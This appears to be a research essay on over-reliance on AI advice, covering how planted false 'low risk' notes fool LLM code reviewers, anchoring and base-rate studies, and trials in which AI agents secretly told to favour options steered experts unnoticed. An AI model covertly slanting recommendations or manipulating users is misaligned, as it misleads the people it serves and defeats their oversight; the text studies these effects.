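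The models seem to have accepted the assurances mainly because they didn't check them. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false claims in alarms and 76% of those in assurances. One model, however, flagged most functions as flawed whatever the notes contained, so they had little effect on it.

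Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain was much smaller on new functions and could have been chance. A separate verification step worked better. The model checked every note against the code in one request, then gave a verdict in a second request that showed it which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could also have been chance. The extra step doubles the number of requests, which matters for a system that reviews thousands of changes a day.

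Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and showed the models single functions without the surrounding program, so the same rates may not apply to ordinary code review. They also did not test RADAR's reviewing model. But a "low risk" label and a statement in a test plan that a diff doesn't change the program's behavior are both assurances. If the reviewing model reads either one before the code, it may stop checking for problems too soon.

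An organisation can reduce this risk by withholding the score until the reviewing model has given its verdict. To measure how independent its checks are, it can plant known faults, as it might with human reviewers, and count how many the second check catches of those the first missed. It would need to repeat the count after replacing either model, since Liu and Gao found that deference varied between models and even between code samples given to the same model.

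## How often people follow wrong advice, and why

People, like the language models that Liu and Gao tested, often accept false assurances without checking them. In recent experiments, people accepted between about 8% and 69% of the wrong advice they received, and in one experiment they rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Researchers partly understand what makes over-reliance more likely, and several of the causes apply to an engineer who approves routine changes.

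### Starting from the AI's number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. Suppose the booking-tool engineer would have put the chance of a fault at 10%, but she sees an AI's estimate of 2% before she has thought about it. She may notice a reason for concern and raise the estimate, but she will probably stop at the first figure that seems reasonable, such as 4%. If she had started from 10% and worked down, she might have stopped at 8%.

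Researchers use a measure called weight of advice to show how far advice moves people:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the engineer first estimates 10%, then sees the AI's 2% and settles on 6%, the weight given to the advice is (6 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. A high weight can be reasonable. For example, averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible and gives a weight of 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average.

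In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated again with an AI's figure on the screen. In their new estimates, they gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. Inaccurate AI figures still influenced them, although less strongly.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold matters more than a small error elsewhere. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the right side followed the AI to the wrong one. In another 29, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the right one. The advice improved the average estimate but spoiled slightly more threshold decisions than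 it corrected. The same could happen with a risk score, because a small shift in someone's estimate changes the decision only when a case is close to the cut-off.

The experiment had no group that made both sets of estimates without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency between sessions.

People also anchor on numbers they believe came from a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a student's exercise after seeing a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Half the teachers believed the suggested mark came from a colleague, and the other half believed it came from an AI.

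| Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the suggestion was too harsh) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 (the suggestion was too generous) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The AI label made a clear difference only when the suggested mark was too harsh. In those cases, it increased teachers' error by 0.3 points, or 22%, after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for teachers' characteristics. But most of the error occurred whichever label teachers saw. No group marked the same work without a suggestion, so some of this error may reflect ordinary disagreement about marks.

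A harsh mark is a little like a decision to hold a release, and a generous mark is like a "low risk" label. If the result carried over, labelling a recommendation "AI" would make engineers more willing to accept a hold but no more willing to accept a release. This is speculative, because marking a student's work is very different from judging the risk of a release.

### The cost of checking

Over-reliance can also be a choice to save effort. Checking advice takes time and concentration, while accepting it has no downside unless the advice is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not always consciously. They tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI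 suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

People accepted more wrong suggestions in larger mazes, where the suggestions were harder to check. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer when the AI's route appeared as a line on the maze, because they could see where it went through a wall. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") didn't help, since following it took too much work. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also over-relied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

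The booking-tool engineer has little reason to check. She might need ten minutes to install the change and try booking a few rooms, and most of the benefit would go to colleagues who would otherwise find their rooms occupied. The check may not be worthwhile for the company either. If one in 450 "low risk" changes is harmful, as in the earlier example, and each harmful change wastes ten hours of staff time, then releasing a change unchecked wastes an average of 80 seconds. A ten-minute check would take more time than it saved, even if it caught every fault. In such cases, accepting the label without checking is a reasonable policy, although it will sometimes produce a bad result.

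Disagreeing with advice can also take effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Some workers only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right ones. The second group marked fewer figures as incorrect and so missed more errors.

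The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that people correct AI less when correction takes extra effort. That is true, but the extra step also made workers less likely to change figures that were already right. Workers who had the extra step were 68% accurate overall, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' characteristics.

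Knowledge, as well as effort, seems to have limited these workers. They caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference. People in the maze study earned money for every correct answer, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Trying harder also doesn't help much if someone doesn't understand the rule. A reviewer who doesn't know how the booking tool handles time zones could study a time-zone fault for an hour without recognising it.

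### Defaults

A preselected "release" makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, as the preselected refusals did for the credit officer. It may also make the engineer feel less responsible for the release, because she has only left a default in place. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If the system held every change by default until she released it, the same tendency would make her too slow to release good ones.

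### Long runs of correct advice

A reviewer learns from experience how often advice is wrong. If it is nearly always right, her checks rarely find anything, and she has less and less reason to check carefully. When one in every 450 changes that the model labels low risk is harmful, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each change and never misses a fault will work for 15 hours, on average, to find a harmful one.

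Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a model can therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining mistakes. The improvement may still be worthwhile. If a better model cut wrong labels from 50 to 20, and reviewers' catch rate fell from 50% to 20% as a result, 16 faults would reach users instead of 25.

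A short run of good advice may not be enough to make people follow wrong advice later. Beck and colleagues showed half of their workers three correct figures first and the other half three wrong ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups judged the next seven. But the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands became less likely to refuse one after 50 or more requests, although tiredness could also explain that.

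### Neglect of base rates

The base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. People often give it too little weight. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, suggest that this explains many cases of over-reliance, because people ask how good the AI is instead of how likely the outcome is. The correct calculation for a warning uses Bayes' rule:

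chance that a flagged change is harmful = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, where the model wrongly flags about 9.7% of the harmless ones, this gives the same 3% as before. Someone who ignored the base rate and assumed that harmful and harmless changes were equally common would get 86%.

This mistake could explain why people take some warnings too seriously, but it is much less useful for explaining why they approve "low risk" changes without looking. An engineer who neglected the base rate would conclude that a change labeled "low risk" had only a 69% chance of being harmless, when the true figure is 99.8%, and so ought to distrust the label. Mikhaylova and colleagues present a theory and a proposed interface but have not yet tested either in an experiment.

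A model can also learn the wrong base rates from its training data. In an experiment on diagnosing colds, influenza and dengue, von Felten and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another on data in which dengue was far too common. They told the 46 participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, but the skewed model's advice still roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. In software, warnings from a model trained mostly on payment-system failures might similarly persuade an engineer that a booking tool was more dangerous than she had thought.

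### Workload

People in a hurry may give more weight to the AI's output because they have less time to form their own view. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving their pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

The number of right decisions that wrong advice overturned was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. But the errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. Each average comes from only 19 estimates, so the difference may be partly chance.

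Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less. A countdown only partly reproduces the pressure of a busy job, which usually comes from a long queue. A reviewer with 60 changes waiting can choose which ones to rush and may choose the wrong ones.

### Diffused responsibility

When several people or systems share a decision, each person may assume someone else will catch a mistake. The engineer may assume the risk model's designers tested it thoroughly, while the designers assume an engineer will read every change.

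Goulas and colleagues offer some evidence that responsibility matters. After the teachers had given their marks, they rated whoever had suggested the 5 on several qualities. According to the researchers' analysis, perceptions of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks, and perceptions of its responsibility for about 47%. (The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.)

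This is weak evidence, because teachers who had left a mark unchanged might have rated its source more favourably afterwards to justify their decision. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions of the experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent. Diffused responsibility remains a plausible cause of over-reliance, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

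### When people reject good advice

People can also trust AI too little. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performed better than humans overall, an effect researchers call algorithm aversion.

Von Felten and colleagues found something similar with their skewed model. Both models gave correct advice in exactly half the cases participants saw, but participants treated the advice very differently.

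| | Balanced model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right: participants switched | 55% | 12% |
| First answer right, advice wrong: participants switched | 42% | 25% |

With the skewed model, people followed wrong advice less often but rejected nearly all the advice that would have helped them. Von Felten and colleagues think participants noticed the excess of dengue and stopped trusting the model. The experiment's design probably exaggerated this effect, because dengue was much more common among the fictitious patients than the instructions implied. A participant who sensibly refused to believe in so many cases would count as under-relying.

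Other researchers have found the opposite of aversion, known as algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people gave algorithmic advice an average weight of about 0.45, well above the usual 0.3. Both findings can be true if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see them make mistakes.

If that is right, the same engineer could rely too much on "low risk" labels, because she rarely sees one turn out wrong, and too little on warnings, because most of them look like false alarms.

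People can undervalue AI advice and still become careless because of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment moved too little towards the AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Weight of advice would measure only the first problem. Fact-checking is closer to low-stakes office work than diagnosis is, so reviewers in office settings may also be careless even if they are sceptical of the AI.

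### Whether training or familiarity helps

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

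In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of cases, and conclude that people were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading. The number of cases behind it matches the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with a first answer that was already right, and people who kept that answer weren't rejecting advice.

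The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance is more convincing because it remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. They suggest military training may explain the difference, but the cadets may also have taken an aircraft-identification task more seriously. One group took part in 2022 and the other in 2025, by which time public experience of AI was quite different.

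Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from following wrong advice. Beck and colleagues found that workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect only on those who were confident with technology, although the difference between them and the others was uncertain. An organisation that chose its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers might therefore get less scrutiny than it expected.

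### Why the rates differ so much

The experiments give very different answers partly because researchers count different things.

| Experiment | Wrong advice accepted | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, online workers | 18% to 69%, depending on the error | Wrong suggestions |
| von Felten and colleagues, paid online participants | 42% (balanced model), 25% (skewed model) | Cases with wrong advice and a right first answer |
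| Kahn and colleagues, public | 18% | Easier trials with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | 9% | All easier trials with AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 8% | Easier trials with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 4% | All easier trials with AI advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts | 7% | All estimates made with AI |

The public's rate doubles from 9% to 18% when only trials with wrong advice count. The pathologists' 7% would rise too, because over-reliance was possible only when the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, and the experts had been right on 80% of those, there would have been 112 opportunities for over-reliance, and the 38 errors would be 34% of them. The chance that an expert would accept wrong advice could therefore be much higher than 7%.

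How hard an error is to spot explains much of the remaining variation. The same workers in the emissions experiment accepted 18% of simple slips and 69% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules. An average across all errors would therefore depend mainly on which kinds the researchers included.

The experiments also differ in how often the advice was wrong. More than half of the emissions figures that counted towards the results were wrong, as were half of the diagnoses and one in five of the maze suggestions. Such frequent errors give people good reason to stay alert. Few workplaces would keep using a model that was wrong half the time, so laboratory results may underestimate how readily people follow a system that is rarely wrong.

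Many experiments use people who have no stake in the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four studies that didn't find it used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers doing tasks they knew little about. The survey attributes the difference largely to incentives, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly. But experts also know more about the subject, and thirteen studies are too few to show whether incentives or knowledge matters more.

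### What this implies for routine approvals

Researchers have rarely measured over-reliance in routine, low-stakes approvals, so any estimate for the booking-tool engineer has to combine evidence from other settings. Her knowledge of the code should make her better than an online worker at spotting a wrong label. But she has two minutes, gains little from finding a fault, can approve with one click, and has probably never seen a "low risk" label fail. In the nearest direct test, run by Anthropic, paid testers who had even less at stake than she does approved more than 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

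A company that has not measured its own reviewers would be prudent to assume that they miss more than half of the harmful changes that a model labels low risk. Such changes may be rare, however. In the example of 10,000 changes, the model labels 9,000 low risk, and 20 of those are harmful. If reviewers approved 12 of the 20, they would follow wrong advice 60% of the time but make this mistake in only about one of every 750 approvals.

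The same reviewers might do more damage by ignoring warnings, because the other 30 harmful changes are among the 1,000 that the model flags. If frequent false alarms led them to approve half of the flagged changes without reading them, about 15 harmful changes would reach users, compared with the 12 they approved because of a "low risk" label. Training reviewers only to be more sceptical of AI could lead them to ignore more warnings.

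## Whether experts notice when a recommendation is slanted

In the experiments on wrong advice, researchers knew the right answer, but many rollout decisions don't have one. Two competent analysts can study the same trial of a voucher scheme, measure its results in different but reasonable ways, and disagree about whether to extend it. If an AI consistently favours one of those ways, an analyst who accepts its recommendation makes no mistake that a reviewer could find, even though the slant may determine whether the scheme is extended.

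In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial of how experts respond to slanted recommendations. They worked with Anthropic, which makes the AI agent they tested. The trial was meant to check the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who use an agent still make the important decisions themselves. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate a programme's effects from those of everything else.

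### A programme with no single right answer

Each analyst advised Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative, on a voluntary advisory service that it subsidised for its members. The analysts had to estimate the service's effect and recommend rolling it out to all farms or discontinuing it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The stakes were similar to those of a voucher scheme, since a cooperative can reopen a service it has closed.

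Before making a recommendation, analysts had to settle four questions, each with two defensible answers. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost. If advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser, yields may rise while value for money barely changes.
- **Comparison method:** levels adjustment or difference-in-differences. Levels adjustment compares enrolled farms with the others after allowing for known differences, such as size. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed after the service began, and assumes that without it both would have changed equally.
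- **Farms covered:** the enrolled farms or the full membership. Farmers who volunteered may have had the most to gain.
- **Weighting:** every farm counts equally, or farms that produce more count for more.

Each choice can move the estimate above or below the board's threshold. Suppose an analyst gets an estimate of 5% by measuring yield per hectare, using levels adjustment, covering only enrolled farms and counting each farm equally. The table shows how the estimate moves if she changes one choice at a time, based on invented facts about the farms.

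| New choice | Invented fact | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per unit of operating cost | The service also raised costs by 3% | 1.05 ÷ 1.03 − 1 = 1.9% |
| Difference-in-differences | Enrolled farms were already 2% ahead, for reasons the adjustment missed | 1.05 ÷ 1.02 − 1 = 2.9% |
| Full membership | 40% of farms enrolled, and the rest would gain only 1% | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6% |
| Weighting by production | Small farms gain 6% but grow 30% of the crop; large farms gain 2% | 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 2% = 3.2% |

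The original estimate of 5% supports a rollout. Three of the four changes lower it to below 3%, and the fourth puts it inside the board's range, where either recommendation would be reasonable. Unless she tried the other four versions too, an analyst could recommend a rollout without seeing how finely balanced the evidence is and how much the recommendation depends on her choices.

### How often analysts followed the agent

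According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four questions and on the final recommendation. The researchers gave the agent hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

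On the four analytical questions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This doesn't mean that the agent changed 86% of their choices, because an analyst with a fixed opinion would still match a coin flip half the time. The researchers therefore compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative:

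86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices depended on the coin. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent's recommendation by chance.

The table shows this result and the three others that the researchers registered, meaning they publicly recorded in advance how they would analyse them. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the agent's preference had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

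| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical questions | +72 points | Below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching after taking a side | +53 points | Below 0.001 |

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant. With about 25 analysts in each randomly assigned group, the 17-point difference amounts to only about four people, so the trial was too small to determine whether there was a direct effect.

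But the agent didn't need to argue for a rollout if it had already influenced the estimate. The preferences randomly assigned for the four analytical questions correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' final recommendations to the board, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory and included only 50 people, so the pattern may be weaker in another sample. It is plausible, though, because the board had set a numerical threshold and the four choices helped determine whether the estimate met it.

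Among analysts who had already stated a preference, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them. The 53-point effect implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed. The 60% probably comes from few decisions, because the agent stated its preference first on 77% of the questions. That leaves at most 46 of the 200 decisions in which analysts spoke first, and the agent would have disagreed with about half of those.

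KIberblick compares the agent's early suggestions to an anchor, although many analysts probably had no opinion yet for the suggestions to shift. On 39% of the questions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely volunteered a reason why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed the agent, but the trial had 50 people, so it could detect only large differences between groups. Expertise seems to help more when there is an error to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided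 the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. An expert can spot an invalid solution this way, but will find no error in a recommendation that is slanted yet defensible.

### How analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's preferences. Analysts who had followed all of those preferences were as confident as the rest.

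When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These figures don't prove that analysts were deceiving themselves. When asked why she chose yield per hectare, an analyst will normally give a reason, not say where she first heard it, and she may have adopted the agent's argument because it was a good one. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager reading the written explanations would learn little about how much of the judgement was the analyst's own.

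People had trouble recognising what influenced their judgement even before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. Experienced estate agents relied on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had used their professional judgement.

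Records of conversations with an AI may be misleading too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The model attributed to people about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of decisions about how to carry them out. But an analyst who tells the agent to measure yield per hectare may be repeating what the agent just recommended. Attributing that decision to her would reflect her formal authority but miss the agent's influence.

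Asking users whether they like an AI's advice isn't a dependable way to detect a slant either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. One AI adviser was neutral. Two others had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and one of those also used established persuasion techniques.

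The slanted advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. The table shows how many participants still called the advisers helpful.

| Adviser | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Slanted | 86.8% | 86.5% |
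| Slanted, with persuasion techniques | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The lower ratings gave some warning of the slant in financial decisions, but in emotional decisions the simpler slanted adviser scored almost as well as the neutral one. A company that checked a recommendation tool only by surveying its users could easily miss this kind of slant.

### Measuring deference without a right answer

In that experiment, researchers could count how often people chose a worse option. The farm trial had no worse option, so accuracy can't be calculated and Schemmer and colleagues' measures of reliance don't work. If an analyst first prefers yield per hectare and the agent persuades her to use yield per unit of cost, both answers are defensible, so her switch is neither correct reliance nor over-reliance. The 86% is a rate of agreement with the agent, and the 72-point difference measures how much of that agreement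 the agent's preference caused.

The coin flip let the researchers measure this by checking whether choices changed with the agent's preference, without having to judge which choice was better. The comparison works only for a group. An analyst who chose the option her agent favoured might have chosen it anyway, and her report wouldn't show the difference. In ordinary work, every analyst's agent may favour the same option, and then even the group comparison is impossible.

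The analysts were new to farming, so they may have been sensible to accept a knowledgeable agent's suggestion when both options were defensible and the choice made little difference to the outcome. But some of these choices involve priorities that the board might want to set itself. Weighting by production, for example, makes results on large farms count for more, and a cooperative with many small members might object if it knew.

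### Benefits of the agent and limits of the trial

The agent also seems to have improved the quality of the analysts' work. About three of the 50 analysts who used it (6%) produced analyses with serious flaws in method or code, compared with about six of the 11 (55%) in a separate group who used no AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it.

The difference in flaws is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 11 analysts chose to take part without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Even if the agent's true benefit is much smaller than this difference suggests, an organisation that banned it to protect independent judgement might also get more mistakes.

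The trial was also limited to one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Almost a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. The booking-tool engineer knows her company and its code, so she would be more likely to start with her own view, although two minutes gives her little time to defend it.

The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly, and analysts would then probably follow it less often.

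The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Registering late is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline result for the final recommendation.

### When several approvals rest on one judgement

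The researchers also ran the agent 123 times without assigning it any preferences. In 91% of those runs, it made the same combination of choices on all five decisions. Each decision had two options, so an agent choosing at random would produce any particular one of the 32 possible combinations only about 3% of the time. The agent therefore had consistent preferences even when none were assigned, though it might have argued for them less forcefully than the agents in the trial.

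Such consistency can create a false consensus, in which several people appear to have reached the same conclusion independently but have all relied on the same source. Suppose the Greenfields board asks three analysts to work separately. Four questions with two answers each allow 16 possible analyses, and suppose nine of them support a rollout and seven don't. If the analysts answered each question independently and at random, the chance that they would disagree about the recommendation is:

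1 − (9/16)³ − (7/16)³ = 74%

Disagreement among the analysts would warn the board that the recommendation depended on how they had done the analysis. But three runs of the ordinary agent would all make its usual combination of choices about 75% of the time (0.91³). If the analysts accepted those choices, the board would receive three matching reports and might conclude that the evidence was strong, even though all three repeated the same analysis.

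Real analysts share textbooks and professional habits, so their agreement was never fully independent, even before AI. They also rejected some of the agent's suggestions in the trial. The problem is likely to be worst when everyone uses the same model and has little time to consider alternatives. For example, the log might show three separate approvals for a change when the engineer, her manager and the release committee had all relied on a summary written by one model.

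The wording of a request could change the analytical choices an agent makes by default. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examines how the framing of a task affects these choices when the evidence stays the same. One test compared a neutral request for an analysis of medical data with requests that stated exactly which causal effect to estimate. The paper concludes that framing may matter less when the user gives such a clear signal. Two teams using the same agent might disagree because one had described the voucher scheme as promising and the other as expensive. Their disagreement would look like independent judgement, even if neither team had considered the analytical choices behind it.

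### Biases that remain after people stop using an AI

Removing a slanted AI may not immediately restore people's independent judgement. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people classified cases in a simulated medical diagnosis task, some of them with advice from a biased AI. Those who received the advice made the AI's errors and continued to make them when they later worked without it.

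A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, reports that the AI's errors were noticeable and that people could do the task well without help. They could therefore have avoided the bias by applying the criteria they already had. The follow-up also found that people warned about possible AI errors acquired less of the bias. This is more encouraging than the results for Skitka's students, who also knew that their aid could be wrong. A warning may be less useful when a recommendation is slanted towards one of two defensible options, because people looking for errors wouldn't find one.

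Other research supports the idea that people learn an AI's biases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. The effect appeared in several kinds of task, including one with a widely used image generator. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study in which a group of clinicians, apparently without intending to, changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. None of this work measured how long an analyst would keep an agent's bias toward one statistical method, or whether an engineer would keep applying a risk model's criteria for a dangerous change.

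If the same thing happens in release reviews, a company that switches off its risk model for a month won't necessarily learn how its reviewers would have judged changes if they had never used it. Their decisions could still reflect the model's bias, so comparing decisions made with and without the model would underestimate its influence. The company could also pass the bias to a new model by training it on those decisions.

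## Where hidden bias comes from and which tests find it

Asking reviewers to watch for a slanted score won't achieve much if they can't tell when the slant has influenced them, as the analysts in the farm trial couldn't. One alternative is to test the score before anyone oversees it, as in Green's proposal that agencies produce evidence for an algorithm before they use it. A better score may also make oversight easier. When von Felten and colleagues trained a model on balanced data, participants became better at judging when to rely on it as they gained experience.

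No single test finds every kind of bias, so an organisation first needs to know where bias can enter.

### Records that measure the wrong thing

A model learns to predict the outcome recorded in its training data, which may be only a stand-in, or proxy label, for the outcome its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of their care, which seemed a good proxy for illness by some measures of accuracy. But the health system spent less on Black patients, who had less access to care, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

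*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that these figures come from one algorithm at one medical centre. But the same mistake is easy to make elsewhere. A change-risk model, for example, usually predicts reported incidents, which are a proxy for harm. Prime Video requires engineers to review incidents afterwards, but Kurup and colleagues acknowledge that not every faulty change leads to a report.

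Missing reports do more damage when some teams report less than others. Suppose two teams each cause 10 faults in 1,000 changes, but one team reports nine of them and the other reports three. The records show fault rates of 0.9% and 0.3%, and a model trained on them would treat the conscientious team as three times as risky. It would also pass an accuracy test, because the test would check its predictions against the same incomplete reports.

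*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that nobody can detect biased labels from the data alone, because a real difference between groups would look the same. It suggests checking the labels against another measure of the outcome, or examining some of the records more closely. For example, a software company could take 30 error spikes from each team's automatic monitoring and count how many led to an incident report.

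Giving the model more information can make the problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common view that a risk model should use all available data. In the example of the two teams, adding the team's name would help the model predict reports but make it worse at predicting faults.

Removing the name may not be enough, because other features can stand in for it. A file's folder often identifies the team, and the number of changes an engineer has made is a rough measure of seniority. If new engineers do cause more incidents, a score based on experience may be accurate on average. But a careful newcomer would get the same score as a careless one, and if a gate kept blocking her changes, she couldn't build the record that would lower her score.

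### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a gate blocks a change, nobody learns whether it would have failed. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are available only for the cases that somebody let through. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve. Banks, for example, see repayments only from the people they lent to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a lending model's accuracy and fairness.

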